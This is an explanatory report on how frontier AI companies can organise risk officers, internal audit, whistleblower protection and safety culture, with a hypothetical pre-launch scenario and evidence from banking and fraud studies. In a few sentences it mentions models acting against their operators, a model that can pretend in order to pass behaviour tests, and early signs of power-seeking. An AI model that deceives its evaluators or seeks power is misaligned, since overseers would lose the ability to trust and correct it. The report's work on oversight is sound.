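# Risk Officers, Whistleblower Protection and Safety Culture at AI Companies, and How Outsiders Can Assess Them

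## What risk officers, whistleblower protection and safety culture are meant to do

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers worry that these models could help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and that some models may come to act against the wishes of the people who run them.

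The leading developers have each published a safety framework, which is a policy on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers agreed to publish their own. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that these policies should centre on an if-then rule. The company picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, and a measurable level of protection to match. If the model reaches that score, the protection must be in place. If the company cannot provide the protection, it pauses development until it can.

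A rule like this depends on someone running the test properly and passing on a bad result, and on someone with enough power holding back a product that the company has spent months preparing. Campos and colleagues call this side of the work risk governance, meaning who does what and who verifies how they do it. It is easy to leave out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers the stages of risk management from planning to mitigation but sets governance aside to keep the scope manageable.

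### Three features of an organisation

A risk officer is a senior executive, often called the chief risk officer, who oversees and challenges decisions about risk without being responsible for the product. An executive responsible for a launch date has reasons to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, so the company has someone else question it. According to Campos and colleagues, the chief risk officer is accountable for the company's risk management process but must not be a risk owner, meaning a manager who makes the decisions about a particular risk. They argue that without such an officer, deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority. In many industries, the officer is supported by a central risk function, a team that tracks risks across the company, questions managers and prepares information for the board of directors.

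Whistleblower protection means laws or company policies that shield people who report dangers or wrongdoing from retaliation such as dismissal. AI companies particularly need reports from ordinary staff, who may stumble on a new danger in a model while doing other work. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024), employees keep quiet for at least two reasons: they fear retaliation, and they feel torn between their values and their loyalty to colleagues. Protection reduces the fear but does rather little to resolve the conflict of loyalty. A non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a current or former employee promises not to criticise the company, discourages people from speaking up.

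Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that decide how people act when safety conflicts with other goals. It matters because senior managers make the major decisions, while people several levels below them create and notice much of the risk. One part of it is speak-up culture, meaning whether staff feel able to raise concerns. A related term in aviation is "just culture", in which nobody suffers for reporting a problem. Campos and colleagues trace safety culture back to what senior leaders tell staff about risk, and say it fails because managers at every level have an incentive to pass good news upward. After a worrying result has passed through four of them, the chief executive may hear that testing went well with a few open items.

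Risk officers, whistleblower protection and safety culture are upstream factors, meaning that each influences many of a company's risk practices at once. Where staff are afraid, that fear is likely to lead the company to run less demanding tests, record fewer incidents and give its board more optimistic briefings. This makes it harder to grade companies with a composite score, which combines several weighted indicators into one number. Scoring both the culture and the practices it shapes can give one underlying fact more weight than intended, a problem known as double counting.

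### The three lines and the board above them

Companies in other industries typically divide these duties using the three lines model. It separates the people who take risks from the people who oversee and challenge them, and keeps both separate from independent internal audit. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, calls the model's origins opaque and presumes it took shape in the late 1990s or early 2000s. It became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it.

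The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for the field, publishes the reference text. It issued a widely used version in 2020 and, according to its *Statements of Position*, replaced it on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), written for clients of an accounting firm, explains that the core structure is the same.

The board of directors decides how much risk the company will accept, appoints management to run the company, and oversees its work. Most directors on a typical audit committee work part-time and rely on executives for information.

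The first line is everyone who makes and delivers the product, and they, rather than a safety department, are responsible for its risks. On Schuett's reading, responsibility at an AI company starts with the lead of a research project or product and runs up to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting this responsibility between two executives, because each can then leave it to the other.

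The second line provides the first with expertise, monitors it and challenges it. It includes the risk officer and the risk team, and usually the lawyers and compliance staff. The risk officer may report directly to the board as well as to the chief executive. Even so, the IIA wrote in 2020 that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions.

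The third line is internal audit, which here means a unit independent of management that tells the board whether risk controls work. (Outside corporate governance, the term often means any check a company runs on itself.) The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who heads the unit, and meets with them without managers present. The auditors need access to whatever people and records their work requires. They make no management decisions, because they could not judge their own decisions independently. Schuett explains that the risk officer tells the directors how large the risk is, while the chief audit executive tells them how far to trust the risk officer's account.

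Outside auditors and supervisory authorities add a further check. All these roles operate at the same time, and the numbering does not mean a problem passes through the three lines in order.

### A dangerous result a week before launch

Suppose a hypothetical company plans to release a new model in a week. Under its safety framework, it may release a model that solves more than 60% of a set of hacking tasks only with a filter that blocks at least 95% of attempts at misuse. In earlier tests the model solved 40%. An engineer has just finished a late run in which the model had better software tools, and it solved 65%. The filter blocks 80%.

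The product team responds first because it owns the risk. It can postpone the launch, improve the filter, or release the model to a small group of vetted customers. It can also rerun the test, or decide that the result does not count because the tools were unrealistic. The team might be right about the tools, but its members have worked towards Tuesday's launch for months, and Schuett warns that developers in this position may play down a worrying evaluation without noticing.

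The risk officer's job is to make the argument for launching harder to win. She can ask for the raw logs and ask why a criminal would not use the same tools. She can get a second opinion from a security specialist and send the chief executive her own written view. If the chief executive still wants to go ahead, she can take the matter to the board's risk committee. Whether the launch waits in the meantime depends on the powers the company has given her.

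The internal auditor can't audit the hacking test from scratch by Tuesday. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even a rapid audit review takes six to eight weeks. The auditor's main contribution would have come earlier. For example, an audit in the spring may have found that the testing team was using weak tools, and the board may then have insisted on better ones, which would explain why the late run took place at all. This week, the auditor can still sit in on the launch meeting, compare the slide for the directors with the log behind it, and tell the committee if they don't match.

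The board's committee can order a delay, ask for another test and take the matter to the full board, which can replace the chief executive in an extreme case, but the committee cannot discover the 65% by itself.

Now suppose that the research lead leaves the late run out of the summary and tells the engineer to drop it. The engineer can go to the risk officer, an anonymous reporting channel if there is one, or internal audit. Schuett recommends internal audit and describes a very similar case, in which an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, and the research lead wants to release it and threatens dismissal. Internal audit does not answer to the research lead's bosses and can take the case to the board. Because it is inside the company, details that would be dangerous in public stay confidential. Schuett concedes that auditors do not typically take such reports.

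With all five in place, the company would probably delay the launch, or at least the directors would know about the 65% when they approved it. The outcome changes a good deal depending on who is absent.

Without a risk officer, the people who decide whether the tools were realistic all want to launch, and the directors may never learn that this was in doubt. If there is a risk officer but no board committee, she can appeal only to the chief executive, whose decision she is disputing.

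A missing auditor is hard to notice. Work might go on as before, which makes the function tempting to cut. But the testing team might have been using weak tools all year. With no auditor to catch this, the model scores 40%, no alarm goes off, and the company launches on time with no problems on record.

If nobody in the product team clearly owns the risk of hacking, a test result can sit in a shared folder while the testing group assumes that the security group is handling it. Schuett calls this a gap in risk coverage, and he wants AI companies to adopt the three lines of defense partly to close such gaps.

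Whistleblower protection for the engineer matters only when a manager suppresses the result instead of passing it on. Almost everything then depends on the engineer, because one frightened employee has the information that the risk officer, the auditor and the directors need. Safety culture determines how often this happens. In a company where people routinely send bad results upward, the engineer reports the number and needs no protection.

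The example makes the model look more reliable than it is, because everyone in it does their job. Schuett cites critics who objected that, in banking, the first line had incentives to put profit ahead of risk, and overseers in the second line were too close to the bankers and picked up their attitudes. The model can also create false comfort. Schuett quotes two researchers who write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The product team may take a chance on the launch because a risk officer is there to stop it.

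There is also little evidence that the three lines model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He found slightly more evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The survey was small and measured only perceptions. Schuett acknowledges that his case for using the model at AI companies is theoretical and rests on plausibility.

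### The case for internal audit

Internal audit is the part of the model that Schuett has argued for at length. In 2024 he wrote that, based on public information, frontier developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, though he allowed that such structures might exist unpublished or under other names. Large technology companies did have internal auditors, but those auditors paid little attention to how AI might affect society.

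He argues that some of a developer's risk practices are bound to be flawed, and he wants someone inside the company whose job is to find out which. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and developers sometimes discover them long after release. Safeguards on a released model can fail, and nobody can recall a model once its files are public. The methods for assessing these risks are also newer than those in aviation or nuclear power.

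His main example is tests for dangerous abilities, which he says can mislead in four ways. The company may never test for a certain ability. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to behaviour in the world. The testers may have built the model themselves. And a test that measures only behaviour would fail on a model that can pretend. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, check whether early results predict later ones, and challenge interpretations that suit the company. With enough technical skill, they could also test for deception themselves.

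They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards fell short of what a model could do. Because a pause is expensive, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are sufficient, and compliance can become a formality. An auditor who attends the meetings and interviews the staff might notice this, which gives the directors a source of information besides the executives. Schuett points to the conflict at OpenAI in 2023, when directors who dismissed the chief executive reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. He admits that nobody can tell whether an audit function would have changed anything.

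Schuett acknowledges three limits. The first is that researchers and executives may find auditors annoying, and audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods and added weeks or months. He answers that haste costs money too. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, losing about $100 billion in value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak support for audits because investors were punishing an error that anyone could see. A company that learned from it might polish its demonstrations without changing its hacking tests.

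The second is capture by management. Auditors are formally independent, but senior managers find informal ways to influence them, and every audit team struggles to stay independent. He therefore wants outside auditors and independent testers as well.

The last limit is that an audit function depends on its members' ability and willingness to find faults, and few candidates know both auditing and AI. Companies can train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and he suggests some of each. Despite these limits, he does not think the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The argument for an audit function is fairly strong for a company that already claims to follow a safety framework, because without an independent check the directors have only management's word that the claim is true.

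### How a company could set one up

Schuett did not specify the auditors' day-to-day work. Gomez and colleagues addressed this question in December 2025 for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact in London. The question had practical importance because developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to assign responsibility for checking that they manage systemic risk adequately, but the code does not specify how.

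Auditors can examine the model, for instance whether the hacking test measures real ability. They can also examine the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, or the company's governance, including who decides on a release and who can overrule them. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round the safeguards. An audit of governance is cheaper and stays current longer, but it can miss the most important problems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet it failed to patch known weaknesses. At the invented AI company, a governance audit would confirm that the risk committee met on schedule, but only an audit of the model would catch the weak tools.

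Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mix of in-house and outside auditors. An in-house team knows the company and keeps its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt that the team can judge its own company impartially. A hired firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the company has to share sensitive material with it. Having a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular reviews combines some advantages of both, and eases the shortage of people that worries Schuett.

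The professional norm is to audit high-risk areas about once a year, but major models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. A finding from last year's audit may therefore concern a model three releases old. More frequent audits would take up the time of the engineers who do the safety work. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance, extra audits for the riskiest areas or after an incident, rapid reviews when something unexpected happens, and automated checks on things like access logs. A company that did all of this would have a serious audit function, but a company with a single auditor who reviews its policies once a year could also say it has an audit function.

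### What a title leaves open

The same goes for risk officers. Two versions of the invented company could each list a chief risk officer on its website. In one, she reports to the head of product, has two analysts, and can be dismissed by the chief executive at will. In the other, she reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, has a team that can rerun the hacking test, and can't be removed unless the directors agree. If both officers wrote the same memo on the Wednesday before launch, it would have very different effects at the two companies.

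A risk officer's reporting line matters most because it determines who hears the officer's objections. An officer who reports only to the head of product has to persuade the person with the most to lose from a delay. Budget matters almost as much, because a risk team without the staff or skill to test a model has to rely on the product team's account of it. Critics of the three lines model have observed that overseers may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

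Banking supervisors treat the dismissal of a risk officer as a matter for the board. The Bank for International Settlements hosts the committee that sets international standards for banks, and the summary of its *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* calls for a risk officer with enough stature, independence, resources and access to the board. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. Under European Union rules, as summarised in Gleiss Lutz's *Financial Regulation*, the larger branches of banks from outside the Union may not remove their heads of risk, compliance or audit unless the supervisory body at head office approves first. An officer with this protection can still lose her job, but the chief executive has to explain the reason to the body that approves the dismissal, so the officer can write more frankly.

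A veto is harder to fit into the scheme. Campos and colleagues want the adviser and the decision-maker to be different people, and a risk officer who can forbid a launch is one of the decision-makers. But if she has no power over timing, the launch can go ahead before her objection is heard. One solution is to let her hold the launch until the board's committee has heard the case. The directors then decide, and the product team gains nothing by stalling.

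### What an outsider can see

A company's structure is the natural thing for outsiders to grade because the company can publish most of it at little risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, raters search each company's policy for any mention of a central risk function or an internal audit team, and give low marks where they find none. But a company may have such a team without mentioning it in its policy, or mention one that nobody listens to.

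Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence that an auditor might need into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, shows what a company intends, and procedural information shows how it means to carry out that intention. Operational information, which comes from interviews, incident records and walking through the process with the staff who run it, shows what people actually do. Technical information, such as system logs and the model itself, shows whether the safeguards work. Each kind is more sensitive than the last, so outsiders get only a partial view because companies have the most reason to withhold the evidence that best shows what happens in practice. In Gomez and colleagues' account of the Boeing 737 MAX, written procedures existed, but it took audits of actual operations to show that staff systematically failed to follow them.

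Authority and culture are hard to observe when nothing is going wrong, even for an auditor with full access. A written right to delay a launch reads the same whether or not anyone would dare to use it. An outsider could learn from the invented company's website that it has a risk officer, a board risk committee and an anonymous reporting channel. To learn whether the officer has ever moved a launch date, or what happened to the engineer after reporting the 65%, the outsider would need records from that week or an account from someone who was there.

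## Statistical studies of risk officers and whistleblowing in other industries

There are too few AI companies, and too few disasters, to test statistically whether risk officers make a difference. Most of the statistical evidence on risk officers comes from American banks, because there are thousands of them, the listed ones have to publish who runs them and what their top executives earn, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit them all at about the same time. The evidence on whistleblowing comes from large American companies of many kinds.

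### An index built from public filings

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether banks with strong, independent risk management took fewer dangerous risks. Without access to internal meetings, they looked for evidence of risk managers' power in annual reports and other filings. Their sample was 72 listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007.

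For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers recorded six things about each bank. Four concern the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person ranked as an executive, whether they were among the bank's five highest-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. The researchers then combined the six into one number using principal component analysis, which sets the weights to capture as much of the variation among banks as possible. This meant they didn't have to decide which item matters most, but the weights don't measure how well each item prevents losses.

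Pay is a good measure of a risk officer's standing because paying someone like a senior executive costs a bank money, while giving them a title doesn't. Banks only had to disclose the pay of their five highest-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that a risk officer outside that group earned slightly less than the fifth. If a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay where they could find it, which meant the bank could still score fairly well on this item. They argue that this substitution works against their hypothesis, and their results were stronger when they gave those banks a zero instead.

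The study measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary gap between two banks), its tail risk the next year was about 5% lower. Comparing each bank with itself over time gave a figure of 13%. So with an index that much higher, the average bank's shares would fall by 4.1% to 4.4% on its bad days instead of 4.7%. Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk in those years was about 11% lower.

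That effect is modest, and it is linked to the index as a whole more than to the risk officer. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index in two, the lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee, not with the officer's relative pay. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither half had a statistically significant link to tail risk. The paper therefore doesn't prove that powerful risk officers make banks safer.

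One of the six items, whether a bank had a risk officer, also stopped helping outsiders tell the banks apart. The share of banks with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, the worst year of the crisis.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

The index leaves out whom the risk officer reports to, which in theory decides who hears an objection. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected this by hand from filings for 2006, the last full year before the crisis. They started with 372 American banks but kept only 85, because the smaller ones didn't publish enough detail. They then looked at shareholder returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when shareholders in the average bank lost 26%.

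Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than other banks, after adjustments for size, capital and other differences. Share returns were about 28 points lower at banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Both results held in many checks, including one that used return on equity instead of share prices.

These effects are enormous, but they rest on thirteen banks. Seven had risk officers who reported to the board, and six had risk officers who reported to the chief executive. If one bank in the group of six had lost 90% instead of 30%, the group's average would have dropped by ten points. The result for banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive is also odd. The other 72 banks fell into neither group, and before the crisis a bank's head of risk more typically reported to the finance chief. If access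 to the top matters most, reporting to the chief executive should work better than that, yet these six banks did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive intent on growth may neglect the risk officer's concerns. That may be true, but a finance chief could neglect them too, and it seems at least as likely that something else was wrong with those six banks.

The disappointing results rest on far more data. Among all 372 banks, returns did not differ significantly according to whether the risk officer sat on the executive board or whether the bank had a risk committee. Among the 85, having a committee was associated with a worse return, though the return improved with each meeting the committee held. On these estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank with no committee, and the average committee met about four times.

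### Commercial governance ratings

Investors can also buy grades of how well a company is governed, but these were a poor guide to how banks would fare in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues describe work by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz on banks in several countries, which found that banks with better scores on the Corporate Governance Quotient, sold by the firm RiskMetrics, lost more. Aebi and colleagues found much the same with other standard measures. An index of 24 takeover defences had no link to returns, and in some of their tests banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, did worse. However, they also cite a study of about 300 American banks in which better governance went with better returns.

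Beltratti and Stulz argue that boards which served their shareholders well pushed for profit before the crisis, which meant taking risks that looked sensible at the time. If they are right, the score measured roughly what its makers intended, how well a board served shareholders, rather than safety.

### How a cautious company can make its risk officer look good

All these comparisons share a weakness. Banks chose whether to have a powerful risk officer, and the banks that chose to have one may already have been different from the others.

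In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, half are cautious and half are reckless. In a given period, 10% of the cautious companies and 30% of the reckless ones have a serious accident. In this example, risk officers have no effect, but cautious companies tend to appoint them.

| Type of company | Number | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, with a risk officer | 40 | 4 |
| Cautious, without one | 10 | 1 |
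| Reckless, with a risk officer | 10 | 3 |
| Reckless, without one | 40 | 12 |

In this example, seven of the 50 companies with a risk officer have an accident (14%), compared with thirteen of the 50 without one (26%). The difference comes from selection, because cautious companies are more likely to appoint a risk officer. A researcher who can't see which companies are cautious would conclude that risk officers cut accidents nearly in half, but if a government then forced the other 50 companies to appoint one, there would still be 20 accidents.

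Reverse causation can bias the comparison the other way. Suppose 100 new companies start the year without a risk officer, and 20 of them have an accident. Alarmed, 15 of those 20 then appoint an officer, and so do 15 of the other 80. At the end of the year, half of the companies with an officer have had an accident, against 7% of those without. Risk officers appear to make accidents more likely, even though every accident happened before the officers were appointed.

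Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's tail risk with its risk management index from the previous year, which addresses the simplest kind of reverse causation. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which accounts for any caution that stays constant but not for a bank becoming more cautious. To address that, they predicted each bank's index from changes at other banks of similar size around 1999, assuming that those changes reflected pressures on banks of that size and not the bank's own appetite for risk. A higher index was still associated with lower tail risk. This is decent evidence that risk officers and committees helped reduce tail risk, provided that banks of similar size didn't also share some other reason to become safer.

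Another of Ellul and Yerramilli's tests used the 1998 financial crisis in Russia, which caused heavy losses at some American banks. If banks learn from losses, the ones that suffered most should have strengthened their risk management most. They didn't, and in the following years their risk management index was lower than other banks'. Ellul and Yerramilli think this fits the idea that a bank's fairly rigid business model or risk culture shapes both how much risk it takes and how much power it gives its risk officer. A bank's appetite for risk can also change over time. They believe that in practice both these changes and risk management itself affect how much risk a bank takes, but concede that the two effects are very difficult to tell apart.

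### When the law required a risk officer

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had them and others had to add them, so the law created something close to an experiment.

In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used data from 2005 to 2018 to compare the two groups before and after. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it, which are much alike except that the law applies only to the larger ones. They could not do the same for risk officers because too few banks were near the $50 billion line. They ran 120 versions of the analysis with five measures of risk (*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*,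 CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). The new officer or committee made no significant difference in 83% of them, while risk went up in 14% and down in 3%.

An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), reported strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the officers or committees. A bank that hired its first risk officer in 2012 could have cited its falling risk as proof that the hire had worked, even though risk also fell at banks that hired nobody.

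This is the best-designed study of the question, and its result is discouraging, but it tests something narrower than Ellul and Yerramilli did. They measured how much standing the officer and committee had, while the law mostly determined whether a bank had them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that a bank could treat the rule as a nuisance or appoint someone unqualified to catch serious problems. They add that a bank might even take more risk because it trusts its new overseers, which would not necessarily be a failure, since banks make money by taking risks.

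Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that banks that set up a risk committee only because the law required it did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up by choice had lower risk, especially if the committee's members had expertise in risk. These banks had smaller losses on their worst days, although their share prices fluctuated more from day to day. The researchers also interviewed chairs of risk committees, who said they monitored actively and did not rubber-stamp, though they would be unlikely to admit it if they did. The chairs said that about half of their meeting time went on regulatory matters.

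The gap between banks that chose to have a risk committee and banks that were required to have one has two possible explanations. A committee may work only where the bank wants it to, or the banks that chose one may have been cautious and would have been safer anyway, as in the table. A legislator considering making risk officers compulsory needs to know which explanation is right, but an outsider who only wants to guess which company is safer does not, because under either one a strong risk function that nobody forced on the company is a good sign. The sign stops being informative once every company has to have a risk function, or once companies learn that outsiders give them credit for it.

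### Who finds corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Obvious candidates such as investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not expose most of them. In the paper's 2007 draft, employees exposed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. People whose job included finding fraud exposed only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards.

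Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by who has information and who has a reason to use it. Employees have plenty of information but rarely benefit from exposing their employer. The hope of a better reputation seems to motivate almost no one except journalists on big stories. Money does motivate employees. The False Claims Act allows whistleblowers to collect a reward when a company defrauds the US government, and Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards increased detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

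A newer study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), supports them with a better method. It used appeals-court rulings that had made these rewards more generous. Whistleblowers didn't choose the rulings, whereas banks choose their risk officers, so selection bias is much less of a concern here. After the rulings, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims, the government would probably have joined a smaller share.

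Neither study tests whether protection from retaliation works. Evidence that rewards lead people to speak up doesn't show that protection does, because a reward gives people a reason to speak, while protection only removes a reason to keep quiet. Dyck and colleagues could also count only frauds that somebody exposed, so their data leave out cases where an employee noticed a fraud, said nothing, and nobody else found out. The 19% is therefore the employees' share of discoveries, and it doesn't measure how often employees who know about a fraud come forward.

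### Why a busy hotline can be a good sign

Most employees with a concern report it inside the company rather than to a regulator or journalist. Sarbanes-Oxley has required listed American companies to have an internal reporting system since 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed companies. The data include the type of problem each report concerned and how management handled it, but not the text of the report.

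About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% business integrity (bribery, conflicts of interest, falsified records), 12% misuse of company property and 8% safety at work. Accounting, the subject the law requires these systems to cover, made up 0.7%.

Stubben and Welch also found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and smaller amounts, even though a company with more misconduct has more to report. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which summarises an earlier draft, reports that a company whose use of its system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less.

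The number of reports equals the number of problems multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose company A has 20 problems and its staff report half of them, which makes ten reports. Company B has 40 problems, but its staff are scared and report only one in ten, which makes four. An outsider who sees only the reports will think B is the better company, although it has twice as many problems and its managers know about far fewer of them.

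Some executives also mistake an absence of reports for success. Stubben and Welch, in an article for NAVEX Global (2018), write that many leadership teams told compliance officers their goal was to have no reports. A company can easily achieve that by not telling staff that the hotline exists. According to their 2018 summary, companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less, as did companies whose accounts had more of the discretionary adjustments that can make profits look higher.

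None of this proves that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The more active companies were also older and more profitable, and Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* notes that richer firms have more money for all kinds of good governance, including hotlines. This is the same problem as in the table of cautious and reckless companies. IZA World of Labor, a reference site on labour economics, also points out that companies encourage internal reporting partly because it makes outside detection less likely, so fewer lawsuits might mean that misconduct stayed hidden rather than that managers fixed it. The data provide some evidence against this, because companies that used their hotlines to keep complaints away from regulators should have had fewer reports to regulators, and Stubben and Welch found no such link. However, the data came from NAVEX, which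 sells hotlines, and covered only its customers.

Still, the direction of the result is enough to cast doubt on reading a high number of reports simply as a sign of many problems. It can also mean that staff trust the reporting system, and an outsider cannot tell which from the number alone.

### What carries over to AI companies

Nobody will be able to repeat these studies on frontier AI developers. Suppose there are ten of them, five with a strong risk officer and five without, and that a strong officer halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. That effect would be much larger than any Ellul and Yerramilli found for tail risk. Yet there is a 47% chance that none of the ten has a catastrophe in ten years, which would leave the two groups with identical records. A single catastrophe would be almost no evidence about the effect of risk officers.

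The sizes of the effects in banking don't transfer to AI companies either. A bank's risk officer deals with losses that happen often enough to measure, and the studies measure success largely by share prices. The harm from a dangerous AI model would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the company. The Corporate Governance Quotient's poor record is relevant because a board's grade for serving investors could easily go to a company that takes more risk with everyone else's safety.

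The finding that transfers best to AI companies is that outsiders can learn little about a company's safety from a risk officer's title or the existence of a committee. These arrangements were a poor guide to the safety of banks that had chosen them before the crisis, and forcing them on other banks afterwards made no clear difference. There is no obvious reason why a title would be more informative at an AI company, where the job is newer and there is less agreement about what it involves. The officer's pay relative to other executives, the committee members' understanding of the risks and how often they meet deserve more weight, because they are evidence that the role has substance. An AI company can fake these too, but that is harder. The case for having the officer report to the board still rests mainly on reasoning, because data from thirteen banks can't add much.

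The finding that employees expose a good share of frauds probably also applies to AI companies, because it depends more on access to information than on anything particular to the industry. If anything, outsiders are worse placed to spot a dangerous model than a fraud, since regulators and journalists had decades of practice at exposing misconduct in established industries, and an unreleased model leaves few public traces. The comparison is weakest on motive, because the employees in these studies responded to money and were reporting plainly illegal acts. An engineer who thinks a hacking test was too easy may have no prospect of a reward and no law to cite.

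If an AI company announces that it received no internal safety concerns last year, outsiders have reason to worry. They learn little from a count of fifty unless the company also publishes how many it investigated, how long that took and what changed as a result. Even then, they won't know what share of problems staff keep to themselves, which no hotline can record. The most direct way to estimate that share is to ask the staff.

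## Measuring safety culture with surveys and accident investigations

Other industries have asked their staff about safety for decades. The idea behind these questions, "safety culture", comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its report on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, as the IAEA (1998) recounts.

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, that make the safety of nuclear plants "an overriding priority". A manager who gives safety and output equal weight would fall short of this standard. The definition also includes attitudes, which nobody can observe directly, so assessors have to infer them from evidence such as what managers do when a repair would delay a restart.

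Later writers defined the term differently. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, lists definitions ranging from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic" and states that there is no universal definition. Two companies could therefore publish safety culture scores that measure different things.

### How a questionnaire becomes a score

Most questionnaires measure safety climate, which is how staff currently think their workplace treats safety. Safety culture also includes habits so familiar that staff no longer notice them and couldn't report them on a form.

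*Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* (Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues, 2011) presents a typical questionnaire, with 50 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement is that management encourages people to follow safety rules even when the schedule is tight. Another is that fear of consequences from management discourages employees from reporting near misses. The safest answer earns four points and the least safe earns one, so researchers reverse the scoring for negative statements such as the one about fear. An engineer who agrees with both statements gets 3 for the first and 2 for the second. Researchers average her scores within each of seven topics and then across her team.

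A team's average means something only if its members roughly agree. Suppose two teams of ten respond to one statement. In team A, five people score 2 and five score 3. In team B, five score 1 and five score 4. Both teams average 2.5, but team A shares a lukewarm view and team B has no shared view at all. A common check compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

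agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance of random answers)

With four options, random answers have a variance of 1.25. Team A's variance is about 0.28, so its agreement is 0.78, which is above the usual threshold of 0.7. Team B's variance is 2.5, so its agreement is −1, which researchers treat as no agreement. They would not report a climate for team B, but the split is worth investigating. Its members may work under two supervisors, or someone may have grouped managers with engineers.

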